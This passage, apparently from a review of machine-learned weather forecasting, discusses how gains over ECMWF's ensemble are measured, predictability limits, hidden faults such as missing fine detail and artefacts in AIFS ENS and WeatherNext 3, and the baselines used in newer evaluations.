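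Researchers also express gains as lead time. Suppose ENS has a CRPS of 80 after four days and 100 after five. A model with a CRPS of 86 after five days is then as accurate as ENS after 4.3 days, so it has gained 0.7 days. This is easier to picture than a percentage, but it depends on how quickly errors grow. If the CRPS of ENS rises only from 98 to 100 between days 13 and 14, a 2% improvement at day 14 counts as a whole day. A gain in lead time also doesn't show how much further errors can fall. Google reports a gain of six hours for WeatherNext 3, which would equal a quarter of the remaining possible gain if that were one day, but only a twentieth if it were five days.

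### Larger networks and more data

Another way to estimate how much improvement remains is to extrapolate from the gains made by larger training runs. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained many versions of one simple network on ERA5, with up to 457 million parameters. They fitted a curve relating the error of a six-hour forecast to the computing budget, then trained two networks with budgets 5 and about 38 times larger than the largest in the fit. In both cases, the error showed signs of levelling off before it fell to the value the curve predicted.

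Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report larger potential gains in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*. For Aurora, ten times as much training data lowered the error measure used in training by a factor of up to 3.2, and extra data generally helped more than a larger network. The two results are compatible because, according to Subramanian and colleagues, Yu and colleagues used smaller training budgets and their networks did not get through the whole dataset even once, so additional training still added new weather. Larger runs repeat the same decades of data, and ERA5 gains only one more year of data each year.

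Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the limit they found comes from the amount and resolution of the data. That would make it a limit of this way of training on ERA5, not of weather forecasting. A plateau in the squared error of a six-hour step doesn't determine how much an ensemble could still improve at five or ten days. Scaling curves are useful for deciding how to allocate computing resources, but they give neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much forecasts can still improve.

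### The error in the truth data

A test cannot show an improvement smaller than the error in its reference data. In 2022, ECMWF's operational analyses and ERA5 differed by about 25 m²/s² for geopotential at 500 hPa, which gives a rough idea of that error. Cheon reports that the ENS mean's one-day forecasts had an RMSE of 45.2 m²/s² against ERA5 that year.

If the difference between the analyses is independent of the forecast error, the two combine as squares, and the forecast error alone is

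√(45.2² − 25²) = 37.7 m²/s².

Halving that error would lower the measured RMSE only to 31.3, a 31% improvement, and removing it completely would still leave 25. By this calculation, the measured RMSE at one day can fall by at most 45%. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different grids.

This upper bound holds only if the forecast's errors are unrelated to ERA5's. A network that starts from ERA5 and was trained on it can predict some of ERA5's errors and so score below 25. Its score would then improve without its forecast of the weather getting better. At longer lead times, the growth of errors in the starting state becomes the main obstacle to improvement.

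### Near-identical runs of a physics-based model

Meteorologists usually estimate the limit of forecasting by running one model several times from almost the same state. The model stands in for the atmosphere, so there is no model error, and the runs differ only because their starting states do. When the runs differ as much as weather maps from randomly chosen days of the same season, the forecast no longer has any value.

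Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this with the 9 km IFS in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran two sets of ten-member ensembles for 20 days from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting differences between members were as large as the present uncertainty of ECMWF's analysis in the first set, and a tenth as large in the second. The runs reached their maximum divergence after 10 to 12 days in the first set and 14 to 15 days in the second. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6, the usual limit of a useful forecast, after around 10 days in the first set and 13 to 15 in the second.

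A tenfold improvement in the starting state thus gained only three to five days. The reason is clearest in the equation that they fitted to the growth of the error:

dε/dt = (aε + b) × (1 − ε).

Here ε is the error variance as a fraction of its maximum, t is time in days, and a is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow. The number b represents error that spreads to larger scales from small processes such as thunderstorms, even when the starting state is nearly perfect. The last factor stops the growth when the error reaches its maximum.

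While ε is small, the time it takes to grow from a starting value ε₀ to some larger value E is

t = (1/a) × ln[(E + b/a) / (ε₀ + b/a)].

This time has a maximum because of b, and would otherwise increase without limit as the starting error approached zero. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.001 per day, with today's starting variance at 1% of the maximum variance. It shows the lead time gained from a better starting state, which is how long that state would take to become as inaccurate as today's analysis. The last column gives the estimates from the actual experiments.

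| Cut in starting error | Starting variance | Gain in this example | Estimate by Zhang, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0064 | 0.7 days | About 1 day |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 2.0 days | About 2 days |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 3.5 days | 3–5 days |
| 100% | 0 | 3.6 days | At most hours more than for 90% |

The first improvements therefore help the most, and almost nothing is left to gain after a cut of 90%. The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Runs that started almost identically lost all agreement in less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, less than 5 days for those below 400 km and less than 10 days for those below 1,000 km.

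The limit of about 15 days comes from only six starting dates, but a pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid diverged at a similar rate. The estimate may be optimistic, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect future models to represent more small-scale processes, which would probably make errors grow faster. The 15-day figure is best read as an approximate upper bound on what better starting states could add in the middle latitudes. It applies only to single forecasts, and the limit for an ensemble mean is about 23 days by some estimates.

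From these results, Rasp and colleagues put the practical limit of forecasting at about 10 days and the ultimate limit at about 15. They attribute half of the difference to better models and half to better starting states. The two studies they cite do not support this split, because both changed only the starting state. The gain of three to five days therefore comes entirely from better observations and data assimilation, and a machine-learning model that starts from ECMWF's current analysis cannot achieve it by improving the forecast step. Neither study measured how much removing model error would add.

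### Adjusting GraphCast's starting state with hindsight

A learned model makes a different experiment possible. Instead of asking how fast small errors grow, researchers can search for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this for GraphCast on a 1° grid, with 732 starting times in 2020. Their method is gradient descent, which also serves to train neural networks:

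1. GraphCast makes a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state.
2. The program compares every six-hour step with the weather that followed, according to ERA5.
3. It calculates how a small change in each starting value would affect the total error.
4. It changes all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this up to 100 times.
5. It extends the forecast by three days and continues, until the forecast covers 14 days.

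After ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in an ordinary GraphCast forecast from ERA5 (a 63% lower RMSE), and it was at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the search to 32 days. In these forecasts, the anomaly correlation for geopotential at 500 hPa stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, almost twice the limit of about 15 days from the near-identical runs.

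Several checks support the result. The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical analysis errors. The improved forecasts were mostly no smoother than ERA5, so the gain does not come from blurring. In a smaller test that used a NASA reanalysis instead of ERA5, errors fell just as much.

But the search uses the weather of the following weeks, so no forecaster could run it in time. Forecasters could add the average of all the corrections to each starting state in real time, but this reduced the error by only 1–2%. The corrections may also compensate for faults in GraphCast rather than errors in ERA5. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the adjusted states, its squared error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses the state at only one of GraphCast's two starting times and works on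 a finer grid.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tested the other explanation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the ERA5 state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast, again with knowledge of the outcome. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a compact correction to the network's fixed weights. The table shows the results for 36 starting times in 2017.

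| What the search could change | Reduction in squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting state | 79% |
| The network, with one correction for the whole forecast | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The network, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

A correction of about 180,000 numbers to the network reduced the forecast error almost as much as a search over 10.8 million starting values. Since changing either the starting state or the model can reduce the same error, we can't tell from the size of the reduction which was wrong.

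To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. The search could change the starting state only if this improved the forecasts of both models. Other improvements had to go into the correction to GraphCast's network. The RMSE for geopotential at 500 hPa over the first ten days changed as follows:

| Forecast from the adjusted starting state | Without referee | With referee |
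|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, original network | 79% lower | 31% lower |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% lower | 21% lower |

The 31% is probably much closer than the 79% to a real correction of the atmosphere's starting state. But Pangu-Weather was not an independent test in the second column, because the search had selected changes that lowered this error. The 14% is a fairer measure of how well GraphCast's corrections carry over to another model, though it also depends on knowing the future.

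There were also signs of overfitting. With the referee, GraphCast's corrected network and the adjusted starting state together lowered the error by 75%. With the original ERA5 state, the corrected network was 7% better on the first day but 9% worse on the fifth, so the correction had apparently adapted to one starting state instead of fixing a general fault. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier conclusion that skill at 30 days is evidence of a longer limit to atmospheric predictability. The 86% is best treated as a very generous upper estimate of how much GraphCast could improve. It isn't a strict bound, because changing the network every day lowered the error further.

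### Why learned models may overstate predictability

The fast growth of very small errors, the b in the equation above, gives physics-based models a finite limit on predictability. Learned models largely lack this growth. If b is zero and a is 0.5 per day, every tenfold cut in the starting variance adds another 4.6 days, without end. Comparing nearly identical runs of such a model would suggest that perfect observations could make the weather predictable for months.

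Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. Thunderstorms and other small, fast processes are mostly missing from ERA5's coarse grid, and most networks are trained on snapshots 6 or 24 hours apart. A network can still learn the average effect of these processes on the large-scale weather, but not how an error in one of them spreads.

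They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given every variable at every step. But their errors grew far too slowly. Only the networks given complete data roughly reproduced the rapid error growth in the equations. All the networks had the same design and were trained on squared error, so the difference came from the data.

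Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran its four networks separately and measured how long the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6. It did so for 9.3 days in the network with 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days in the network with 1-hour steps. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network, while in the 1-hour network they grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 test because the 1-hour network runs 24 times as often, so its own errors accumulate, and because it produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

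Probabilistic training has not solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent probabilistic models and found that errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models still missed the rapid early growth of very small errors.

None of this makes their forecasts worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that learned models are accurate partly because they avoid this error growth, and that a physics-based model is not automatically right where the two disagree. Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts followed the real weather, as recorded in ERA5, rather than another GraphCast run. They originally took this as a sign that small-scale errors affect large weather systems less than the standard theory assumes, but their later experiments make overfitting at least as good an explanation. The evidence for their original interpretation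 would be stronger if a method could find such starting states from past observations alone and then improve forecasts of future weather.

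## Errors that average scores do not show

A learned ensemble can score better than ENS at nearly every location and still get the overall weather pattern wrong. RMSE and CRPS are normally computed separately for each variable and location, so they don't measure whether the rain in one valley is consistent with the rain in the next, or whether the wind is consistent with the pressure.

Suppose a storm either brings 10 mm of rain to two neighbouring towns or misses both, with equal chances. In one ensemble, half the members have rain in both towns and half have none in either. In a second ensemble, half the members also have rain in any given town, but rain is drawn independently for each town. Half the members therefore have rain in only one town, which never happens with this storm. The table gives the average scores in mm, and lower is better.

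| Score | Rain in both towns or neither | Rain drawn separately for each town |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each town | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CRPS of the two towns' total | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| CRPS of the higher of the two amounts | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Energy score | 3.54 | 4.27 |

The ordinary CRPS cannot tell the two ensembles apart. The next two rows are pooled scores, which combine several places into a total or a maximum before calculating the CRPS. The energy score extends the CRPS to many places at once:

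energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Here X, X′ and y are whole sets of values, and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets.

GenCast beat ENS on pooled scores for regional maxima, and FGN beat GenCast on pooled scores for regional averages. These results are good evidence that the members of these ensembles are spatially coherent over the areas tested, but pooled scores can still miss errors in fine detail or in the relation between two variables.

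### Too little or too much fine detail

A power spectrum measures how much a map, usually of wind, varies at each size of weather feature. Researchers calculate it by splitting the map into waves of different lengths and finding the energy in each. For wavelengths between about 400 km and a few thousand kilometres, the energy is roughly proportional to the cube of the wavelength, so waves 400 km long have about a thousandth of the energy of waves 4,000 km long. A forecast can therefore lose its shortest waves with little effect on RMSE, and because of the double penalty, the loss can even improve the score.

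Forecasts from models trained on squared or absolute error have too little fine detail. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* (2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 over ten days in July 2021 and found that Pangu-Weather's winds had too little energy in features smaller than about 1,000 km, in both the lower and upper troposphere. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that most of the learned models they tested began to lose energy at scales between 1,000 and 500 km. Most of these models use a 0.25° grid, but their winds were only about as detailed as those of ICON, a German physics-based model, on an 80 km grid.

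This matters to anyone who uses the map for more than a value at one point. ECMWF gives the example of software that identifies weather fronts by their sharp temperature contrasts. In AIFS Single, which is trained to minimise squared error, these contrasts weaken as lead time increases, so the software finds a shorter total length of front.

The newer ensembles largely solve this problem. Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that the spectra of GenCast's members closely match ERA5's after both one day and 15 days. The learned ensemble in *ArchesWeatherGen* is closer to ERA5's spectra than ENS is for three upper-air variables after one day, and for all tested variables after seven days. The model was trained on ERA5, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

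At the smallest scales, some of these ensembles have the opposite fault and contain too much energy. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarises a 2026 study in which Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues examined a year of GenCast forecasts for 2021, looking at winds at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. GenCast did well for large weather systems, but in features smaller than about 400 km its energy rose with lead time, whereas in HRES and ENS it fell. On maps of how sharply the wind changes from place to place, the jet stream had clean edges in HRES, while grainy noise covered GenCast's map. The team found the same excess in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS. This is compatible with the close match that Price and colleagues found, because the smallest features contain very little of the total energy.

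*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026) found a similar rise at 500 hPa in GenCast and AIFS ENS. It suggests that the rise comes from the models' noise, which has no spatial pattern because both models draw their random numbers independently for each grid point. FourCastNet 3, whose noise varies smoothly across the globe, had no steady rise at the smallest scales but had an artificial peak near 400 km.

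The evidence for excess noise is stronger than the explanation of what goes wrong physically. The September study attributes the falling energy in ENS to a transfer from small features to large ones, while Kim and colleagues attribute it to dissipation, the loss of motion to friction. A spectrum alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The September study also used only one starting date, and it started AIFS ENS from ERA5 even though ECMWF had fine-tuned the model on more detailed operational analyses. Some of the added energy may therefore come from the model returning to the level of detail in those analyses.

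### A small loss of accuracy in AIFS Single v2

In May 2026, ECMWF replaced AIFS Single v1.1 with v2, accepting slightly worse scores in return for more realistic maps. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes v1.1 as trained on mean squared error and in operation since 27 August 2025. Chantry and colleagues report that v2's scores mostly improved over the first five days and that its forecasts depart from the climatology by more realistic amounts, although this slightly worsened RMSE and anomaly correlation. They still consider v2 "a more useful forecast."

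The formula for damped forecasts gives a rough estimate of how much the RMSE rises when forecast anomalies become more realistic in size. If the forecast anomalies have a correlation of 0.8 with the real ones, raising their size from 85% to 90% of the real size increases the RMSE by about 1%. This change alone would not affect the anomaly correlation, which ignores the size of the anomalies. The loss in anomaly correlation therefore suggests that some of the new detail is in the wrong place.

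It is hard to tell how much the extra detail worsens v2's scores, because the analysis changed along with the model. ECMWF also did not test whether people make better decisions with v2. Its judgment is most convincing for users who need realistic fronts or storm winds, and less convincing for those who only want the best single estimate of temperature six days ahead.

A second, less debatable improvement in v2 is its Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Clare and colleagues report that in v1.1 the rising and sinking air did not form uniform columns and vertical motion was too strong near the top of the atmosphere. In v2 the columns form correctly and have the expected strength. Verification scores did not improve as a direct result, so the standard tests had given little sign of a fault in one of the atmosphere's main circulations.

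### Wind that does not fit the pressure

Outside the tropics and well above the ground, wind and pressure are closely linked. Air flows roughly along lines of equal pressure, and it flows faster where the lines are closer together. This relation is called geostrophic balance:

wind speed ≈ change in geopotential per metre / f,

where f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude, and is about 0.0001 per second at 45°. If geopotential changes by 1,000 m²/s² over 500 km, the wind should be about 20 m/s. Suppose a forecast has this geopotential pattern but a wind of only 15 m/s. The RMSE registers a wind error of 5 m/s, but not that the wind contradicts the forecast's own pressure map.

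Smoothing can preserve this balance, since the average of two balanced maps is also balanced. The balance is lost when a network weakens the wind more than the pressure pattern. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Bonavita found in 2024 that learned models had difficulty reproducing the balance. His result predates most of the newer ensembles.

For these ensembles, the best available evidence comes from a related test that splits the wind into a rotating part, which circles highs and lows, and a diverging part, which flows into or out of an area. In large weather systems close to geostrophic balance, the rotating part is much stronger. Kim and colleagues found that in GenCast the two parts became equally strong in features smaller than about 400 km, as they would in random noise. The September study found the same in the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. This Google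 model computes large-scale motion with physical equations and small-scale processes with a neural network, so the equations alone did not prevent the fault. The likely source is the random noise that the network adds at the start of the forecast, which is not in geostrophic balance.

The fault in GenCast's winds is at smaller scales, where forecasts lose accuracy within a few days anyway. It therefore matters more for mapping the jet stream's edges than for predicting a storm's position next week. Neither result means that GenCast's large-scale winds are out of balance.

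### The growth of tiny differences

Learned models mostly lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences in starting conditions that limits predictability in physics-based models. Selz and Craig first reported this for Pangu-Weather in 2023. In their 2026 study, they tested six learned models. Five were trained to minimize squared or similar errors, and the sixth, GenCast, is an ensemble model.

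The researchers ran five forecasts with each model, starting from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis. For GenCast, they used the same random numbers in every forecast so that only the starting state differed. The main reference was ICON on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. In ICON, the variance of the wind between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

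Selz and Craig also checked where the differences grew and whether making the starting differences smaller eventually stopped extending the forecast. For the second check, they ran each model for 45 days, with ICON on coarser grids.

| Model | Fast early growth | Where differences grow | Limit to predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes | Areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | No | Much the same areas as in ENS | None found |
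| GraphCast | Yes | Spread across the map as noise | About 15 days |
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Spread across the map as noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet 2, GenCast | Weak | Spread across the map as noise | Slight signs only |

The fast growth in the last three rows is caused by rounding errors rather than weather. Graphics processors run these models at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny starting differences. When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 2 on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared, and in GraphCast the differences shrank to about a fifth of their size. Anyone who measured only the growth rate would have wrongly concluded that GraphCast reproduces the butterfly effect.

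*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* looked for the same effect in the normal spread of four learned ensembles. Its conclusion that they miss the rapid early growth rests mainly on NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, NeuralGCM's spread started at less than a tenth of ENS's and did not catch up. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 started with about as much spread as ENS, which was already at its maximum at that scale, so there was no rapid growth left to observe. Selz and Craig's method is the better test because its starting differences are small enough for rapid growth to be visible.

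Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another sign that learned models follow different rules from the atmosphere. In August 2026 they trained a network on ERA5 to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. It was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the same design run forwards. A physics-based model cannot be run backwards like this because friction and mixing erase differences as time moves forwards. In reverse, small errors grow so fast that the calculation breaks down.

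These faults seem to matter little for ordinary forecasts. The real uncertainty in the starting state is a thousand times larger than in Selz and Craig's main test, and after about two days differences grew at a similar rate in all the models. Selz and Craig see no sign of harm to current forecasts, but they mention possible exceptions, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone moving into the middle latitudes. In such cases, small-scale errors might spread fast enough to spoil a forecast downstream, though their experiments did not test this.

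### Artefacts in AIFS ENS

ECMWF publishes lists of known faults for AIFS, as it does for the IFS. The table combines ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* with the limitations that Lang and Magnusson listed for the first operational version in 2025.

| Forecast | Fault | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure and low-level temperature | Unphysical values | Around mountains, mainly after day 10 |
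| Temperature at 2 m | Occasional unrealistic cold | High ground and some regions such as the Red Sea, after day 7 |
| Precipitation | Traces, usually under 0.1 mm in six hours | Deserts and other dry regions |
| Cloud cover | Blocky patterns with a resolution of about 1° | Throughout the forecast, but not in the starting state |
| Ensemble spread | Too wide | Several upper-air variables, for example 850 hPa temperature from day 2 to day 8 |

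Some of these faults are less serious than they look. A strange temperature at 1000 hPa over the high Andes describes air that does not exist, because the surface there is far above that level. The trace rain is a better example of a fault that average scores miss. An error of less than 0.1 mm hardly affects the CRPS, but over 40 periods such errors can add up to as much as 4 mm in ten days in a place that should stay dry. A count of rainy days in the Sahara based on these forecasts would be badly wrong.

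AIFS ENS v2, introduced in May 2026, includes changes aimed at several of these problems. It limits variables to physically possible values, so it cannot predict negative rain, and it was trained to reduce forecast errors at several spatial scales instead of only point by point. Clare and colleagues report that v2 has fewer artefacts and less spurious light precipitation, but they give no figures for the improvement.

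### Artefacts in WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3 uses the same training method as FGN and had lower errors than AIFS ENS v2 in a six-week comparison in summer 2026. *WeatherNext 3* reports that the model's individual ensemble members contain hexagonal patterns matching the mesh inside the network, most clearly in rain and in the separate output for weather stations. The paper attributes these patterns to training on the CRPS separately at each point.

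Temperatures in the station output can also jump between one six-hour step and the next, and within each step a member tends to be too warm or too cold everywhere. As in FGN, each step's random numbers apply to the whole globe. This helps keep FGN's members spatially coherent, but in the station output it seems to shift all stations together.

Tests at single stations can miss such a shift. Suppose the forecast errors at 100 stations are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If an ensemble has the correct total spread of 1 °C at every station, but 0.3 °C of it comes from a shift shared by all of them, the spread of the average is about 0.31 °C. The ensemble looks calibrated at every station, but its spread for the average is about three times too large. An electricity company might need that average to forecast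 demand for heating.

Google found the same kind of shift in rain and cloud during development. It largely removed the problem by adding the CRPS of the global average to the training target. Adding this term for stations made the hexagonal patterns worse, so Google left it out there.

The pooled results for rain are much better. *WeatherNext 3* compares the model's six-hour rainfall forecasts with those of ENS over areas of different sizes, using both the average and the highest amount in each area. The model's performance does not systematically worsen as the areas grow. This supports using it for rain over areas such as river basins, although the reference was IMERG, a NASA satellite product that Google also used in training. The paper also reports that the median and other summaries of the ensemble are mostly free of artefacts. The artefacts therefore matter much less to a user who needs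 only the chance of frost at one station than to someone who feeds individual members into a flood or power-grid model.

### Storm winds and tropical cyclones

The strongest winds of a cyclone cover so little of the globe that errors in forecasting them barely change a global average score. If the forecast winds are 15 m/s too weak over an area 100 km across, and the global RMSE for wind is 3 m/s, this error raises the RMSE by about 0.02%.

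Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, compared two-day forecasts of Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland and Britain in January 2025. AIFS Single v1.0 placed the strongest wind better than ECMWF's physics-based IFS did, and its lowest pressure was similar, at 935–940 hPa. But its peak wind was only 33 m/s, compared with 46 m/s in the IFS. The force of wind on a building rises with the square of the wind's speed, so the AIFS forecast implied about half the force. This is one storm, and AIFS Single was trained on squared error, but in ECMWF's spectral-nudging experiments the newer AIFS ENS also made the strongest tropical cyclone winds too weak. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* also warns of gaps in its plots of cyclone wind and pressure.

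Learned models can avoid predicting cyclone winds that are too weak. The error comes partly from the training data, because ERA5's 31 km grid cannot represent the narrow ring of strongest wind around a cyclone's eye. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3 also learn from IBTrACS, an archive of observed cyclone positions, wind speeds and sizes, and predict these values directly. According to *WeatherNext 3*, WeatherNext 2 and a nearly identical Google model were the best learned models for cyclones in the 2025 season.

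In tests on cyclones around the world in 2024, WeatherNext 3 had slightly smaller errors in track and maximum wind than WeatherNext 2. But its forecasts of wind speed and storm size were more overconfident, possibly because its larger network overfitted the small number of past cyclones. A model can therefore forecast intensity better on average but give a worse estimate of the chance that a storm will become much stronger than expected. The tests did not include ENS, so they do not show how either model compares with it on intensity.

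### Heavy rain

In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson compared forecasts of the storm from two ensembles, ENS and AIFS ENS. Both gave early signs of an extreme event and reproduced the general pattern, but both predicted too little rain, and AIFS ENS predicted less than ENS. Lang and Magnusson consider the coarser grid of AIFS ENS a likely factor.

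AIFS ENS also predicted less rain than ENS on average over a half-degree box, which is larger than either model's grid cells, so the difference cannot be only a matter of the coarse grid missing local peaks in rainfall. A coarse grid can still reduce rain over such a box, because it flattens the mountains that force moist air to rise. One storm is not enough evidence to tell whether this difference is typical.

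Good average rainfall scores also don't show how well a model predicts extreme rain. WeatherNext 3 lowers the CRPS for rain at short lead times by up to 10–60% compared with WeatherNext 2 and ENS, depending on the reference data. The gains are largest around the threshold between rain and no rain. *WeatherNext 3* tests individual thresholds only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain gives too few cases for a reliable result. A full day of rain at that rate would total 16 mm, less than 4% of the highest total in Storm Hans. Google leaves extreme rain to future work.

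### Physics-based models as a reference for diagnosis

Physics-based models are hardest to replace in research on error growth. There is only one atmosphere, so nobody can observe how two nearly identical atmospheres diverge. The best available substitute for observation is a simulation that resolves thunderstorms. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable than learned ones for this research, even where their forecasts are no more accurate.

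ECMWF's forecasts are a useful but imperfect reference for fine detail in the wind. ICON, run on a 2.5 km grid, has more energy than the IFS in features smaller than about 400 km, and Selz and Craig think ICON can simulate these features better. A learned model with more energy than the IFS at these scales is therefore not necessarily wrong. GenCast's rotating and diverging winds are equally strong, which resembles noise whatever the correct amount of energy is, so this is stronger evidence of a fault than the extra energy.

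ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, also makes errors that recur in particular kinds of weather, and Magnusson finds that the learned model AIFS reduces some of them. A disagreement between a learned model and the IFS is therefore a reason to check which one is wrong. Observations can be used for this where they exist, as they do for cyclone winds and rain.

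## What newer tests compare against

*WeatherNext 3*, a September 2026 paper from Google, compares the company's newest model mainly with its previous one, WeatherNext 2. Google's researchers still describe ENS as the long-standing gold standard among physics-based ensembles, but they use it mostly for variables that WeatherNext 2 does not forecast, such as cloud cover and solar radiation. The paper's first author, Stephan Rasp, was also first author of the 2023 paper that set out HRES and ENS as standard baselines. Other recent tests look at damaging weather, at forecasts three or four weeks ahead, or at models that need no analysis. In several of these, learned models do not clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, so ECMWF is still a useful baseline there.

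### A different baseline for each task

For each task, Google's researchers chose suitable truth data and used what they considered the best available model as the main baseline. The table gives the main results. All but the last row come from 2024 forecasts by a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data up to the end of 2023.

| Task | Baseline | Truth | CRPS of WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper air | WeatherNext 2 | HRES-fc0 | About 5% lower in the medium range |
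| Temperature at 2 m | WeatherNext 2 | Airport stations left out of training | Up to 30% lower |
| Temperature at 2 m | ENS | The same stations | Up to 40% lower |
| Rain | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | IMERG satellite estimates | Up to 60% lower |
| Rain | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | US weather radar | Up to 30% lower |
| Rain | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Rain gauges | Up to 10% lower |
| Upper air, July–August 2026 | AIFS ENS v2 | Each model's own starting analysis | About 10% lower in the first week |

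The 5% gain in the upper air equals about six hours of lead time. WeatherNext 3 appeared a little over a year after its predecessor, so lead time grew roughly twice as fast as the historical pace of a day per decade.

WeatherNext 2 was still better for some variables six hours ahead, and occasionally at 12 hours. This hardly matters in practice, because a global forecast reaches users about seven hours after its nominal starting time, when the six-hour mark has already passed.

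Google therefore also tested rain forecasts by when users can get them. Suppose someone at 16 UTC wants to know whether it will rain at 18 UTC. WeatherNext 3 starts a new forecast every hour, using recent satellite images. The newest forecast available at 16 UTC has a nominal start of 09 UTC, so its lead time for 18 UTC is nine hours. If the same model started only every six hours, the user would have to rely on the 06 UTC run, with a lead time of 12 hours. Hourly starts gained two to three hours of lead time for rain. A table that counts lead time from the nominal start, as WeatherBench 2 does, cannot show this gain.

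Google also handles resolution differently from WeatherBench 2, which averages every forecast onto a 1.5° grid. Google interpolates coarser forecasts to the grid of the truth data, which is 0.1° for surface variables. This is closer to what a user at one place experiences, but a model with a coarser grid now scores worse for missing detail as well as for forecasting badly. When Google scored both of its models only at shared points 0.5° apart, WeatherNext 3 still scored better, but by a smaller margin.

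Two of Google's technical choices affect the comparison with ENS in opposite directions. Google took the ENS forecasts from two archives, one of which stores them at reduced resolution, and estimates that the reduced resolution raised ENS's CRPS for 2 m temperature by about 0.02 °C. It also scored ENS with the fair CRPS and WeatherNext 3 with the plain CRPS, which favours ENS because the plain CRPS is about 1.6% too high for a calibrated 64-member ensemble. Either effect could matter for a 2% lead over ENS but would matter little for a 40% lead.

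### What the station and rain results measure

WeatherNext 3 has a separate output for temperature and humidity at weather stations. In 2024 its station data included about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 stations in regional networks. Google kept a random 5% of these stations out of training, so the test at airports covers about 250 stations.

The 40% lead over ENS at these stations reflects both better forecasting and something like built-in post-processing. WeatherNext 3 has learned from thousands of stations how local temperatures differ from the analysis, while ENS received only a correction for height. The wind result is smaller but easier to interpret, because Google did not train the model on station winds. Its ordinary gridded forecasts still had a CRPS about 5% lower than ENS's at short lead times.

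Leaving out random stations is also a fairly easy test of how well the model works at new locations. Many of the networks are dense, so a station left out of training often has neighbours that were included. The model's errors at the unseen stations were only a few per cent larger than at the others. During development, Google found strong biases in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. It reduced them by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values taken from the analysis.

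WeatherNext 3 forecasts rain better than WeatherNext 2 at short lead times when tested against IMERG, radar and gauges, but its advantage shrinks from 60% to 10% as the truth data become less like its training data. It was trained on IMERG and on PARDIG, Google's own satellite-based rain estimate, whereas WeatherNext 2 learned rain only from analyses. WeatherNext 3's IMERG-trained output scored best against IMERG, but it did worse than the PARDIG-trained output against radar and about equally well against gauges. Some of the 60% therefore comes from learning characteristics specific to IMERG. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because the gauge test used 24-hour totals at single points and the other two used six-hour totals.

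### Six weeks of live forecasts

For the comparison with AIFS ENS v2, Google used operational forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, a period too recent to be in either model's training data. Both models had been trained on some data from the new IFS Cycle 50r1.

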